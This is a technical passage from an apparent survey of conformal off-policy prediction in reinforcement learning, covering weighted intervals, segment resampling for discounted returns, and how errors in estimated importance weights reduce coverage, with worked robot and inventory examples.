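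They therefore used only cell averages in their experiments. This restricted them to a small problem with discrete states and rewards.

### Scores that let the interval move

Correct weights do not guarantee a short interval. The usual quantile-based score is symmetric. It moves both ends of the old policy's range, l(x) and u(x), outwards by the same amount, so the interval stays centred on the old returns, as it did in COPP's experiments. If the new policy's returns are mostly higher, extending the interval upwards to reach them also extends it downwards.

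Foffano and colleagues avoid this by using two scores, l(x) − y for the lower end and y − u(x) for the upper end. Each score has its own weighted threshold at level 1 − α/2, q₀ for the lower end and q₁ for the upper. The interval runs from l(x) − q₀ to u(x) + q₁, and either threshold can be negative. The return has probability at most α/2 of falling below the interval and at most α/2 of falling above it, so coverage is still at least 1 − α.

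With ten tasks, the 5% and 95% quantiles of the robot's total cost are 10 and 31 under the logging policy. If the log is long enough for the weighted thresholds to be accurate, the symmetric score needs a correction of 15 to reach 90% coverage, which gives an interval from −5 to 46. Separate scores raise the lower quantile by 3 and the upper quantile by 18, which gives an interval from 13 to 49. The length falls from 51 to 36, and the interval no longer includes impossible negative costs. Its upper end is slightly higher because the symmetric interval's whole 10% error rate could come from costs above the interval.

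A simpler variant uses the return itself as the score and takes its weighted α/2 and 1 − α/2 quantiles. Foffano and colleagues call this the shifted-values method. It requires no quantile models, so errors in such models cannot put the interval's centre in the wrong place. But it also loses the information those models provide about how returns vary with the start state.

### The inventory experiment

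In 2023, Foffano and colleagues tested these scores on a simulated store that can hold ten items. Each day the store decides how many items to order, pays for the order and for storage, and earns money from a random number of sales. They used two versions. Average daily demand was ten items in the first and six in the second, which also had a higher fixed charge per order.

The logging and target policies all mixed an optimal policy with random ordering. The logging policy chose an order at random with probability 0.4 at each decision, and the target policies did so with probabilities from 0.15 to 0.65. Episodes contained 20 or 40 decisions. The target coverage was 90%, and the results were averages over 30 runs, each using the start states of 2,000 test episodes.

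The baseline was a bootstrap method without a coverage guarantee. It took calibration episodes with the same start state and weighted their returns, using the same estimated weights as the conformal methods, to estimate the lower and upper quantiles of the return under the target policy. It used resampling to stabilize these estimates.

With 20 decisions, the symmetric score kept its coverage at every exploration rate, but its intervals widened around a fixed centre as the difference between the policies grew. The intervals from the separate scores and the shifted-values method moved with the new returns, and they were shorter and had better coverage. The bootstrap intervals were similar to these when the policies were similar. When the policies differed more, the bootstrap intervals were too short and in the wrong place, and their coverage fell quickly.

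With 40 decisions, the bootstrap reached 90% coverage only when the target policy was almost the same as the logging policy. All the conformal methods had higher coverage than the bootstrap. Foffano and colleagues acknowledge that this comparison somewhat favours the conformal methods, because the bootstrap could also have included a conformal calibration step.

The mean squared weight helps explain why the longer episodes were harder. For the most distant target policies, with exploration rates of 0.15 and 0.65, it is about 1.22 per decision, which compounds to about 56 over 20 decisions and about 3,200 over 40. Doubling the episode length therefore reduces the effective share of the data from about 1.8% to 0.03%. Each target's exploration rate differs by only 0.25 from that of the policy that collected the data, so even a moderate change of policy can be difficult to evaluate over 40 decisions.

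### Larger state spaces and whole trajectories

Cell averages fail in continuous problems, where two episodes almost never share both a start state and a return. For CP-Gen, the conformal method that also uses synthetic episodes, Mandyam and colleagues therefore average over episodes with similar start states and scores. A small neighbourhood contains few episodes, so the average is noisy, while a large one mixes episodes whose true weights differ. They suggest choosing the neighbourhood size by cross-validation on the old policy's value.

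CP-Gen's weights are even more uneven than those above, because its score compares a real episode with a synthetic one. Both episodes come from the logging policy, so the method multiplies their action weights. If both followed the robot's probabilities independently, the mean squared weight of a pair would be 4^K, compared with 2^K for a single episode. Mandyam and colleagues reduce this unevenness by capping the largest weights at about the square root of the number of episodes, or 316 for a log of 100,000. The cap makes the intervals shorter and more stable, but it introduces bias that their coverage theorem does not account for.

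Another approach is to weight fewer decisions at a time. *Conformal Prediction Beyond the Horizon* weights stretches of k steps, and warns that the weights become hard to estimate if k is too large and the policies differ substantially.

*Conformal Off-Policy Prediction for Multi-Agent Systems* (Kuipers, Tumu and colleagues, 2024) introduces MA-COPP, a method for predicting the movements of several interacting agents when one or more of them change policy. It produces a region that should contain the future paths of all the agents at every step. This is more informative than an interval for the return when safety depends on where a vehicle is at a particular moment.

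They avoid estimating the weights by predicting the changed agents' actions along with everyone's positions. Once the outcome includes the actions, the weight is the product of known action probabilities, with no averaging needed. They then drop the actions from the region, which cannot reduce its coverage of the positions. However, the weights are as uneven as episode weights. For the robot, the effective sample size after ten tasks would be 98, compared with more than 8,100 under the true outcome weights.

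COPP's grid of candidate outcomes is impossible here because the outcomes have up to 72 dimensions. Kuipers and colleagues instead use the fact that a candidate's threshold rises with its own weight. If they knew the largest weight among all the paths that belong in the region, they could use its threshold for every candidate, and the resulting region would contain all of those paths. They search for this weight by simulating paths from a learned model. The search can miss it, and the region may then be too small.

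In one experiment, three agents had to spread out over three landmarks, and one of them switched to a policy that sometimes forced it to move down. MA-COPP maintained the target coverage of 95% until the probability of the forced move reached 0.2, then fell below it, though by far less than unweighted conformal prediction did. Some prediction regions were unbounded because the new path's own weight was too large. For the two smallest policy changes, no regions were unbounded with 8-step predictions, but 1% and 5% of test cases had unbounded regions with 12-step predictions. For larger changes, the share was between about 5% and 7% at both lengths. An unbounded region always contains the true path, so these cases raise the measured coverage but give an operator no information.

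The second experiment used three simulated racing cars and predictions only four steps ahead. The logging policy acted randomly 20% of the time. When the target policy acted randomly 70% of the time, unweighted regions covered 93.0% of paths and MA-COPP covered 95.5%. MA-COPP's threshold was about 6% larger than one calibrated directly on data from the target policy. Kuipers and colleagues left out results for larger changes in policy, where the weights can grow so quickly that the guarantee becomes trivial.

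## How can an interval be built when the full return is never observed?

All the methods so far score logged episodes that have ended, but some processes have no fixed end. A patient with diabetes needs treatment for life, and a robot may keep working until someone replaces it, but the log of each stops after some number of decisions. Every logged return is then incomplete, so these methods have no outcome to score.

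The usual return for such a process is discounted. A reward h steps ahead counts only γ^h times its value, where the discount factor γ is a number below 1:

G = R₀ + γR₁ + γ²R₂ + …

Suppose the robot works forever, with γ = 0.8. Its expected discounted cost is 3.10/(1 − 0.8) = 15.5 under the target policy and 9.5 under the logging policy. After k tasks, a fraction γ^k of the expected cost is still to come, which is 33% after five tasks and about 1% after 20. With γ = 0.99, 74% would still be to come after 30 tasks, so an engineer who treated the observed part as the whole would greatly underestimate the cost. A small γ makes the missing part less important, but it also gives late accidents little weight. With γ = 0.8, a cost of 10 in the 21st task adds only 0.12 to the return.

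### Completing the return with a model

In *Conformal Prediction Beyond the Horizon*, Gan, Lu and colleagues (2025) fill in the missing part with a random draw from a learned model. Their method has five steps:

1. Split the log into training and calibration data. On the training data, fit a model of the return distribution under the target policy for every state s. Call its mean v̂(s).
2. Cut the calibration data into segments of k decisions, and complete each segment's return with a draw from the model.
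3. Draw a fixed number of segments at random, with probabilities proportional to their importance weights.
4. Score each drawn segment by the absolute difference between its completed return and v̂(s), where s is the state in which it starts. Use a high quantile q of these scores to form the interval v̂(s) ± q for a new starting state s.
5. Repeat the third and fourth steps many times and combine the intervals.

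Gan and colleagues mostly fit the model with quantile temporal-difference learning, which stores estimated quantiles of the return for each state. After a transition from s to s′ with reward r, the algorithm multiplies each quantile of s′ by γ and adds r, then compares each quantile of s with these comparison values. It moves the estimate for level τ up in proportion to τ when a comparison value is higher, and down in proportion to 1 − τ when it is lower. These movements balance when a fraction τ of the comparison values lies below the estimate. The algorithm keeps separate quantiles for each action and draws the next action from the target policy, so that it can learn about that policy from the old log.

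The model's quantiles already form an interval, but the algorithm learns partly from its own predictions and may not converge to the true return distribution, even when there are few states. The conformal step is meant to correct the resulting errors.

The completed return is called a pseudo-return. For a segment that starts at time t, it is

G̃ = Rₜ + γRₜ₊₁ + … + γ^(k−1) Rₜ₊ₖ₋₁ + γ^k · (a draw from the model at state Sₜ₊ₖ).

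If three of the robot's tasks contribute 1, 10 and 1 before discounting, the observed part of the return is 1 + 8 + 0.64 = 9.64. If the model's draw for the remaining tasks is 15, it adds 0.512 × 15 = 7.68, so the pseudo-return is 17.32. Using the model's mean instead of a draw would remove the randomness of the later tasks. With k = 1, the pseudo-returns would then have a standard deviation of 3.4, compared with 5.7 for the true return, and the interval would be too narrow.

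The smaller k is, the more the pseudo-return depends on the model. Suppose the engineer's model describes the old policy instead of the new one, so its mean return is 9.5 instead of 15.5. With correctly weighted segments, the pseudo-returns then average 10.7 for k = 1, 13.5 for k = 5 and 15.4 for k = 20. When k is small, calibration mostly compares the model's predictions with other predictions from the same model.

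### Drawing segments from a replay buffer

The calibration segments form a replay buffer, a store of past experience from which an algorithm samples at random instead of in order of time. A segment's weight is

w = [P₀(s₀) / P_cal(s₀)] · [π\*(a₀ | s₀) / π_b(a₀ | s₀)] · … · [π\*(aₖ₋₁ | sₖ₋₁) / π_b(aₖ₋₁ | sₖ₋₁)].

The k action ratios correct for the change of policy, as before. The state ratio is needed because new episodes begin in starting states, while logged segments can begin at any point in a run. If the robot's gripper is sound in 80% of starting states but in only 40% of logged states, segments that begin with a sound gripper get a ratio of 2 and the others get a ratio of 1/3. Gan and colleagues estimate this ratio with a classifier trained to tell starting states from other logged states.

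Weights over short segments are much less uneven than weights over whole episodes. A thousand runs of 30 tasks contain 26,000 overlapping segments of five tasks. For the robot's change of policy, the effective sample size would be about 800 if these segments were independent, whereas weights over all 30 tasks would leave practically no effective sample.

Gan and colleagues resample because resampling needs weights only for logged segments. The weighted quantile from the earlier sections also needs the new episode's own weight, which depends on the episode's first k actions and the states in between, but only the starting state is known when the prediction is made. The average weights of Foffano and colleagues avoid this problem but are hard to estimate for long episodes.

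If the weights have a known maximum, the engineer could instead give the new episode that maximum weight, much as in Zhang and colleagues' variant that weights every episode. For the robot, the maximum is 3^k, which is 243 for k = 5, small compared with 26,000 segments, but about 3.5 billion for k = 20.

Each round of resampling gives a slightly different interval, so the last step combines B of them by the same kind of vote as for repeated selection. The final interval leaves out a return if more than a share ξ of the B intervals exclude it, and each of these has a target coverage of 1 − αξ. Since they all have the same centre, the vote selects one of their half-widths. With ξ = 0.8 and α = 0.1, the target coverage of each interval is 92%, and the final half-width is roughly the 80th percentile of the B half-widths.

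### What a wrong tail costs

Gan and colleagues prove that, as the number of calibration segments grows, coverage is in the limit at least

1 − α − (weight error) − √(2Lγ^k W).

The weight error is defined as before, but for segment weights. The last term, the tail loss, comes from the learned model. L is an upper limit on the density of the true return. W is the model's Wasserstein error, which is the Wasserstein distance between the modelled and true return distributions in the worst state, averaged over training sets. The Wasserstein distance between two distributions is the smallest average distance that probability must move to turn one into the other. For outcomes on a line, it equals the area between their cumulative distribution functions. W is 6 for the robot model with a mean of 9.5, because that model is too low at every quantile and the means differ by 6.

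The factor γ^k appears because the pseudo-return and the true return treat the first k rewards in the same way, and discounting shrinks any error in the rest. The square root comes from an inequality that Xu, Xie and colleagues (2025) used to bound lost coverage in *Wasserstein-regularized Conformal Prediction under General Distribution Shift*. Suppose that at some point the model's distribution function is higher than the true one by g. To the right of that point, the model's function cannot fall, and the true one can rise with a slope of at most L. The gap therefore shrinks at a rate of at most L, so the area between the functions is at least that of a triangle with height g and base g/L, which is g²/(2L). This means g is at most √(2L × area).

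Xu and colleagues prefer this distance to total variation, which measures how much probability is misplaced but not where the distributions differ. Total variation would also not reflect the benefit of a larger k, since it need not decrease when a misplaced outcome moves closer to its correct position.

The table gives the tail loss for L = 0.2, W = 0.5 and γ = 0.8, together with the share of segments that remains effective for two changes of the robot's policy.

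| Decisions per segment, k | Tail loss | Effective share, quick work from 20% to 60% | Effective share, quick work from 20% to 25% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 | 50% | 98% |
| 5 | 0.26 | 3% | 93% |
| 20 | 0.05 | 0.0001% | 73% |

Longer segments reduce the tail loss but require multiplying more action ratios. This is manageable for 20 decisions when the change of policy is small, but difficult for even five under the robot's larger change.

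These losses are worst cases. A normal return with a standard deviation of 2 has a maximum density of about 0.2. If the model has the right shape but is 0.5 too high in every state, W is 0.5, and for k = 1 the bound guarantees only 50% coverage from a nominal 90% interval, although the actual coverage would be about 89%. The bound is therefore more useful for showing how the loss depends on k than for predicting its size.

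The constant in the bound also needs a correction. The proof applies the density limit L to the score |G − v̂|, but the absolute value adds the densities on the two sides of v̂, so the score's density can reach 2L. For a two-sided interval, the tail loss should be √(4Lγ^k W), which raises the three values in the table to 0.57, 0.36 and 0.07. A one-sided bound on cost, with G − v̂ as the score, does not need this correction.

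### The experiments

Gan and colleagues tested the method on three main problems, with a target coverage of 90% and k from 1 to 5. They repeated each setting 50 times according to the main text, but 100 times for the first two problems according to the supplement.

The first problem was a chain with two states and γ = 0.8. Rewards were normally distributed with standard deviation 1 and a mean of 2 on leaving the first state or 1 on leaving the second. The log held 400 runs of 30 steps. Under the logging policy, the chain moved from the first state to the second with probability 0.4 and back with probability 0.8, and under the target policy these probabilities were 0.5 and 0.7. The second problem had a two-dimensional continuous state and two actions, with 200 runs of 30 steps and again γ = 0.8.

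In both problems, the intervals taken directly from the learned quantiles covered too few returns, while the calibrated intervals stayed close to 90%. The supplement gives figures for the chain, including larger values of k, with ξ = 0.8 and 100 repetitions:

| k | Coverage, same policy | Length | Coverage, new policy | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 87% | 7.78 | 87% | 7.57 |
| 2 | 90% | 8.24 | 91% | 8.13 |
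| 3 | 91% | 8.56 | 92% | 8.47 |
| 5 | 92% | 9.00 | 93% | 8.90 |
| 8 | 94% | 9.50 | 94% | 9.26 |

Gan and colleagues attribute the excess coverage at large k to the difficulty of estimating the weights and keeping the segments nearly independent, and recommend k = 2 or 3. Action ratios cannot be the main reason, because coverage rises just as much when the policy stays the same. Much of the excess comes from the vote. If the tail were exact and the segments independent, the 80th percentile of half-widths each set for 92% coverage, computed from 400 draws, would cover about 93% of returns. On this reading, coverage rises towards 93% as the model matters less, and it is 90% at k = 2 partly because the model is too narrow, which offsets the extra width added by the vote.

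Gan and colleagues tuned ξ using accurate returns from long simulated runs, which an engineer with a truncated log does not have. In the chain, a poor choice of ξ did little harm to coverage, which stayed between 90% and 97% for every ξ from 0.1 to 0.9 and k from 2 to 4. But it did affect the width of the intervals, whose average length for the new policy and k = 2 was 10.17 with ξ = 0.1 and 8.07 with ξ = 0.9.

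The third problem was Mountain Car, the simulated car in a valley, with γ = 0.99. The logging policy followed a trained policy 30% of the time and acted at random otherwise, while the target policy followed the trained policy 20% of the time. The return model was a kernel density estimate, a smoothed histogram, of returns from simulated runs of the target policy. The calibrated intervals covered close to 90% and did better than the quantiles of the density estimate, but they varied more between repetitions than in the other problems. Because the return model used simulated runs of the target policy, this experiment does not show how well the method works with only logged data.

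All three tests are mild because the change of policy moves no action probability by more than ten percentage points, compared with 40 for the robot. In the chain, five action ratios reduce the effective sample by only about a fifth. The first two problems are also mild because the return from the start of each run was almost fully observed. With γ = 0.8, a run of 30 steps contains all but 0.1% of the expected discounted weight.

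The supplement also compares the method with that of Foffano and colleagues on the chain, with a fixed horizon of 20 steps and 100 repetitions. Both methods used separate scores for the two ends of the interval. Gan and colleagues report better coverage and length for their method with k = 2 and 3. However, they estimated the weights for the other method by linear regression, which Foffano and colleagues had avoided in their own experiments. The alternative, cell averages, cannot be applied directly to the chain's continuous returns, so the comparison is reasonable for this problem. But it tests only one way of estimating whole-episode weights, so it does not show how weighted conformal prediction would perform with good weights.

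### How distribution-free is the guarantee?

The abstract of *Conformal Prediction Beyond the Horizon* describes the intervals as distribution-free, in that the method does not assume a particular family of return distributions. However, its guarantee is much weaker than the one for complete episodes with known weights.

Resampling's coverage guarantee holds only in the limit of a long log, even if the weights and the model are exact. Weighted conformal prediction puts the new episode's weight at infinity, which protects against outcomes that a short log misses. Resampling lacks this protection because it can only repeat what is in the log. About 29% of logs with 20 of the robot's tasks contain no accident. For the cost of a single task, resampling from such a log always gives a 90% bound of 4 or less, whereas the weighted method cannot exclude a cost of 10.

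More calibration data does not remove the dependence on the learned tail either. Suppose every task costs exactly 1, so the discounted cost is always 5, and the model always predicts 4.9. With k = 1, every pseudo-return is 1 + 0.8 × 4.9 = 4.92 and every score is 0.02. The interval runs from 4.88 to 4.92 and never contains the true cost, although W is only 0.1. A larger k widens the interval, but never enough to reach 5. The theorem excludes this case because a return that is always 5 has no density. It also excludes Mountain Car, where each step gives a reward of −1 until the car reaches the goal, so the return can take only discrete values. Gan and colleagues remark that such returns do not require the density condition, but their proof of the tail loss uses it.

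Drawing the tail from a model also assumes the Markov property, that the future depends on the past only through the recorded state. If quick work wears out the gripper and the log does not record the wear, the model draws the same tail after five quick tasks as after five careful ones. Methods that score complete episodes do not need this assumption, because the logged return already includes the effects of wear.

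Finally, segments from one run remain dependent even after random sampling removes their order, because two segments that share four of their five tasks contain much the same information. The main proof avoids this problem by splitting the log into whole runs and letting the number of independent runs grow. But the algorithm splits individual transitions, so the model may be trained and calibrated on data from the same run.

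Work on ordinary split conformal prediction suggests that this dependence is a smaller concern than the tail. For data from a single Markov chain, *Conformal Predictions under Markovian Data* (Zheng and Proutiere, 2024) bounds the loss of coverage by a term of order √(t_mix ln n / n), where n is the number of calibration points and t_mix is roughly the number of steps the chain takes to forget its starting state. Keeping only one point in every K, with K suited to the chain, reduces this term to order t_mix/(n ln n) and hardly changes the width of the intervals.

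Barber and Pananjady (2025), in *Predictive inference for time series*, prove a sharper result without thinning. For a stationary series and a model trained on separate data, the loss is at most

τ/(n + 1) + 2β(τ)

for any gap τ, where β(τ) measures how far the parts of the series before and after a gap of τ steps are from independent. They also show that no bound of this form can be better by more than a constant factor. If the robot's tasks are independent, segments of k tasks that start at successive tasks are dependent only while they overlap, so β(k − 1) = 0. With 1,000 such segments, the loss is at most 0.4 percentage points for k = 5 and 1.9 points for k = 20. When the model comes from an earlier part of the same series, Barber and Pananjady add further terms for the calibration points that follow closely after the training data.

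Neither result covers weighted resampling, and both concern the next point of the same series rather than a new run under another policy. But the loss they describe disappears as the log grows, while the loss from a wrong tail remains until the engineer improves the model or can use longer segments.

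## How much coverage is lost when the weights are estimated?

A longer calibration log corrects neither wrong importance weights nor a wrong tail. If the engineer computes the weights from a wrong estimate of the logging policy, the interval converges to a wrong limit as the log grows. Lei and Candès bounded the loss of coverage under covariate shift, and Taufiq and colleagues extended their bound to a change of policy.

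### The bound and its proof

Let w be the true outcome weight and ŵ an estimate from the training episodes, scaled so that it averages 1 under the logging policy. The weight error is

Δ = ½ E_b |ŵ(X, Y) − w(X, Y)|,

and the interval built with ŵ covers the return of a new episode with probability at least 1 − α − Δ.

The proof treats the estimated weights as exact weights for a slightly wrong target. Multiplying the logging policy's density by ŵ gives a density that integrates to 1 because of the scaling. Call its distribution P̃. The weights ŵ are exactly right for P̃, so the interval would cover an episode drawn from P̃ with probability at least 1 − α. The real episode comes from the target policy's distribution P\*. For any given log, the interval covers a fixed set of pairs (x, y). The probabilities of that set under P̃ and P\* differ by at most the total variation distance, which is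 the largest difference between the two distributions' probabilities over all sets. Both distributions add up to 1, so P̃'s total excess over P\* equals its total shortfall. The largest difference is therefore Δ, half of the total absolute difference.

Coverage also has an upper bound if no scores are tied and E_b[ŵʳ] is finite for some r of at least 2:

coverage ≤ 1 − α + Δ + c·n^(1/r − 1),

where c depends only on r and the size of that moment. The last term limits how far the weighted quantile can overshoot its level, which is at most the largest share of the total weight that one episode can have. With n episodes, the largest weight grows no faster than n^(1/r) while the sum grows like n. If only the second moment is finite, the term shrinks like 1/√n. Foffano and colleagues prove the same two bounds for whole episodes.

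The scaling of the estimated weights is easy to overlook because it never changes the interval. Taufiq and colleagues use it in their proof but leave it out of the theorem. Suppose the training episodes contain no accident, so the engineer sets the weight of a cost of 10 to 0, while the other two weights are exact. Without scaling, half the mean absolute error of the weights is 0.09, which would imply at least 86% coverage for a 95% interval. But with a long log, the interval's bound is 4 and its actual coverage is only 82%. After scaling, Δ is 0.18 and the guarantee is 77%, which is correct. *Calibrated for Which Policy?* (2026), which applies the method to learned simulators of an environment, states the loss as E_b|ŵ − w|, without the factor of one half. That version is valid even for unscaled weights, for which it also gives 77% here.

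### A wrong estimate of the logging policy

Suppose the engineer has to estimate how often the robot worked quickly under the logging policy, and the true rate is 20%. The engineer divides the target policy's probabilities by the logging policy's estimated probabilities to get action weights. For each cost, the engineer then averages these weights over the logged episodes with that cost.

| Estimated quick rate | Weight of careful and quick actions | Quick rate for which the weights are exact | Δ | 90% bound, long log | Guaranteed coverage | Actual coverage |
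|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.44 and 6 | 77% | 0.069 | 10 | 83.1% | 100% |
| 20% (correct) | 0.5 and 3 | 60% | 0 | 10 | 90% | 100% |
| 30% | 0.57 and 2 | 47% | 0.053 | 10 | 84.7% | 100% |
| 50% | 0.8 and 1.2 | 27% | 0.131 | 4 | 76.9% | 82% |

The third column describes P̃. With an estimated rate of 50%, quick episodes carry 0.2 × 1.2 = 0.24 of the weight and careful ones 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64, so quick episodes make up 0.24/0.88 = 27% of the total. The engineer has in effect computed a correct interval for a policy that works quickly 27% of the time. Under that policy only 8% of episodes cost 10, so the 90% bound is 4. The bound drops from 10 to 4 once the estimated rate exceeds about 43%.

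With a correct outcome model, COPP's own formula gives slightly larger weight errors for the last two rows (0.062 and 0.134) but the same bounds.

### Worst-case and actual loss

With an estimate of 30%, the theorem allows a loss of up to 5.3 percentage points, but the robot's interval loses no coverage. With an estimate of 50%, coverage is 82%, about five points above the guarantee. The theorem bounds the loss for the worst possible set of outcomes, and the interval is usually a different set.

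For the bound of 4, the wrong weights imply 91.8% coverage, but the true coverage is 82%, a difference of 9.8 points. The worst set for these weights contains only the cost of 1, to which they assign a probability of 79.1% instead of 66%. If the engineer had asked for 79% coverage, the bound would have been 1, which would have covered 66.0% of episodes, against a guarantee of 65.9%. So the guarantee can be almost exact, and improving it requires more information than Δ.

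Pournaderi points out that only sets of the form "score at most t" matter, so the coverage loss is at most the largest gap between the score's distribution functions under P̃ and P\*. This gap depends on the score and can be much smaller than Δ. *Conformal Prediction under Exponential-Tilt Joint Shift* (2026) notes that two scores with the same estimated weights have the same coverage guarantee but can differ in actual coverage. With the estimate of 50%, for example, the quantile-based score from the first section still gives the interval from 1 to 10, which covers every episode.

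Estimated weights can even make coverage vary less from log to log than the true weights do. Pournaderi proves this for covariate shift when the weights are estimated partly from the calibration data. The same effect occurs in the robot example if we treat the action as part of the context. Suppose the engineer ignores the known rate of 20% and uses the share of quick episodes in the calibration log. The weighted log then always consists of exactly 60% quick work, however many quick episodes it contained. With 100 episodes, the standard error of the estimated share of costs up to 4 falls from 6.4 to 6.1 percentage points. However, the exact guarantee for short logs is lost, because the weights now depend on the calibration data. An engineer who uses the bootstrap to measure this variation must also re-estimate the weights in every resample, because Pournaderi shows that holding them fixed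 gives the wrong variance.

### Why the data give little warning

The weight error depends on the true weights, which the engineer doesn't know, so the engineer can't tell from an interval with 90% nominal coverage whether Δ is 0 or 0.13. In the robot example, the wrong interval looks better because it is shorter. The effective sample size is also misleading. It is 97 out of 100 episodes with the wrong action weights of 0.8 and 1.2, but only 50 with the correct weights, because the wrong weights are more even.

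Some errors can be detected from the average weight. True weights average 1 under the logging policy, and the weights of 0.8 and 1.2 average only 0.88, which is easy to notice in a log of 100 episodes. But wrong weights can also average 1. Suppose the floor is wet half the time, with the accident risks from the first section, and the old policy worked quickly in 5% of wet episodes and 35% of dry ones. The engineer's model of that policy leaves out the floor and gives 20% for every episode. The weights are then 3 and 0.5, and they average exactly 1. Accidents make up only 9% of the weighted log, so the 90% bound is 4, but the target policy has an accident in 18% of its episodes.

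Comparing the contexts would reveal this error. The policy doesn't affect the floor, so correct weights must leave wet floors at half of the total, but here their share falls to 31%. *Anytime-Valid Confirmation of Covariate Balance for Prespecified Corrections* (2026) develops a test of this kind for covariate shift that an analyst can repeat as data arrive. However, a balance test can only check recorded contexts and cannot detect errors in the outcome model.

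A few episodes under the new policy would allow a more direct check. Pournaderi compares the weighted distribution of logged scores with the unweighted distribution of scores from a small sample from the new policy. A significant difference shows that the weights are wrong or that the environment has changed, but failing to find a difference proves little when the sample is small. For the weights based on a 50% estimate, the engineer would need about 85 new episodes to have an 80% chance of detecting the error with a 5%-level test on the share of episodes with a cost of 1. About 15 of those episodes would end in an accident, and the engineer used the log to avoid such accidents.

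A classifier can also measure the distance. Given equal numbers of episodes from P̃ and P\*, the best possible classifier would have an error rate of (1 − Δ)/2, or 43% for Δ = 0.131. *Mask-Conditional Conformal Prediction* (2025) uses a trained classifier's error rate in an estimated lower bound on coverage for data with missing values. The bound rises as the error rate approaches 50%. For a new policy, this again requires outcomes under that policy, and a weak classifier could miss an important difference.

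### Rare actions and large weights

Small estimation errors matter more when overlap is weak. Suppose the old policy worked quickly in only 1% of episodes and the engineer estimates 2%. The weight of a quick episode is then about 30 instead of 60, and Δ is 0.070. This error of one percentage point does more damage than the ten-point error in the earlier table, and it is also likely. A training log of 100 episodes has an 18% chance of containing exactly two quick episodes and a 37% chance of containing none, which would leave the engineer with no data for estimating the weight.

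Capping the weights at some limit B, also called clipping, biases them downward. Wang and Goel (2026), in *Weight Clipping for Robust Conformal Inference under Unbounded Covariate Shifts*, observe that the data reveal the size of this bias. True weights average 1, so the weight lost through clipping is

E_b[(w − B)⁺] = 1 − E_b[min(w, B)],

where (w − B)⁺ is the amount by which w exceeds B, or zero. They estimate this loss and raise the coverage target by the same amount, plus a margin for sampling error.

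For the robot, clipping the outcome weights at 2 changes only the weight on the cost of 10 and lowers the average weight to 0.94. Costs up to 4 then have 87.2% of the total clipped weight, so with a target of 85% the bound is 4, which covers only 82%. Raising the target by six points to 91% restores the bound of 10.

The correction can make intervals uninformative when episodes are long. In the ten-task example, capping episode weights at 316, the limit CP-Gen would use for 100,000 episodes, lowers their average from 1 to 0.857. To compensate, the coverage target for a 90% interval would have to rise by 14 points. That would put it above 100%, so the corrected interval would have to contain every possible cost.

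Wang and Goel also clip the weights while learning them, which prevents a few rare points from dominating the fit. They tested this on photographs from wildlife cameras, with calibration and test images from different locations and a target coverage of 80%. Over 30 trials, the average coverage of unweighted conformal prediction was clearly below this target. Weighted prediction came close to 80% with and without clipping, and coverage varied least with clipping. When they raised the cap on the weights to 40 or 80, coverage fell well below the target.

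Their guarantee still contains a loss that no one can estimate from the data, which arises when the true clipped weights lie outside the family of functions that the learning method can represent. The method also needs contexts from the new distribution, and an engineer has no such sample of returns under an untried policy. The engineer can still use the correction for clipping, because it needs only the log.

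Even knowing the weights exactly may not be enough if they are unbounded. Wang and Goel give the example w(x) = 1/(2√x) for x uniform between 0 and 1, which has a mean of 1 but an infinite mean square. Clipping at B loses only 1/(4B), or 5% for B = 5. Pournaderi shows that without clipping, heavy-tailed weights can slow the convergence of coverage and make normal approximations invalid. If the probability of a weight above t falls like t^(−1.5), halving the error can take about eight times as much data instead of four.

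### Sample sizes for whole episodes

Foffano and colleagues prove that their cell averages put every estimated weight within e of the truth with probability at least 1 − δ if each cell (one start state and one return) contains at least

(M − m)² / (2e²) · ln(2·|X|·|Y| / δ)

episodes. Here M and m are the largest and smallest possible episode weights, and |X| and |Y| are the numbers of start states and returns.

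The simulated store can order between 0 and 10 items, so it has 11 actions. If the exploration rate is 0.4 for the logging policy and 0.2 for the target policy, the probability of the optimal order is 0.6 + 0.4/11 = 0.636 under the logging policy and 0.8 + 0.2/11 = 0.818 under the target policy. The ratio of target to logging probability is therefore 9/7 for the optimal order, and it is 0.5 for every other order. Over 20 decisions, the largest episode weight is (9/7)²⁰, or about 152, and the smallest is almost 0.

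For an error of 0.1 with 95% confidence, the first factor is about 1.16 million. With 11 start states and 100 possible returns, the logarithm is 10.7, so each cell needs about 12.4 million episodes. The total for all 1,100 cells is almost 14 billion, and more if some returns are rare. With 40 decisions, the largest weight is about 23,200, and each cell needs about 23,200 times as many episodes.

These numbers are far too pessimistic, because Hoeffding's inequality uses only the largest weight. The mean squared episode weight is (8/7)²⁰, or 14.4, so the variance within an average cell is at most 13.4. By a normal approximation, about 5,000 episodes would give the same accuracy in one such cell, and about 22,000 would give it in all 1,100 cells at once. Rare returns are still a problem, because the engineer would have to log 500 million episodes to collect 5,000 examples of a return that occurs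 once in 100,000 episodes.

### When good quantiles can replace good weights

For a fixed treatment, Lei and Candès proved that coverage approaches 1 − α in long logs if either the weights or the quantile models are accurate, a property called double robustness. If the weights are accurate, Δ is small and the bound above applies. If the quantile models are accurate, the range from l(x) to u(x) already contains 90% of returns in every context, so 90% of scores are at or below zero among stable patients and also among frail ones. Reweighting the two groups doesn't change that percentage, so the threshold stays near zero even if the engineer's weights are wrong.

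Taufiq and colleagues state that their result lacks this property. With a fixed treatment, one can fit the quantiles without weights, using the patients who received it to learn how returns depend on the context. But when the target policy is random, fitting its quantiles requires weights, because the log contains returns under the old policy's mixture of actions. Wrong weights then make both parts of the method inaccurate, so their result on long logs assumes that the weights and quantiles are accurate.

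Good quantiles from another source would not solve the problem either, because COPP's weights also depend on the return. Within a single context, wrong weights can give low costs too much weight relative to high ones, which is how the weights based on a 50% estimate overstated the coverage of the robot's bound of 4.

Double robustness holds again if the interval is computed after the policy has chosen its action, because the action can then be treated as part of the context and the problem becomes an ordinary covariate shift. An engineer who needs the interval before deployment can't use this approach.

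Another approach is to make the estimate of coverage itself doubly robust. Let m(a) be a model's estimate of the probability that an episode with action a costs at most 4. The estimated coverage of the bound of 4 is

Σₐ π\*(a) m(a) + (1/n) Σᵢ ŵᵢ · (1{yᵢ ≤ 4} − m(aᵢ)),

where ŵᵢ is the action weight of logged episode i. If m is correct, the second sum averages zero for any weights. If the weights are correct, it removes the model's error.

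| Estimated coverage of the bound of 4, long log | Correct weights (0.5 and 3) | Wrong weights (0.8 and 1.2) |
|---|---|---|
| Correct model, m(quick) = 0.70 | 82% | 82% |
| Wrong model, m(quick) = 0.85 | 82% | 87.4% |

When the weights and the model are both wrong, the remaining error is the product of their errors, so it is small if both errors are small.

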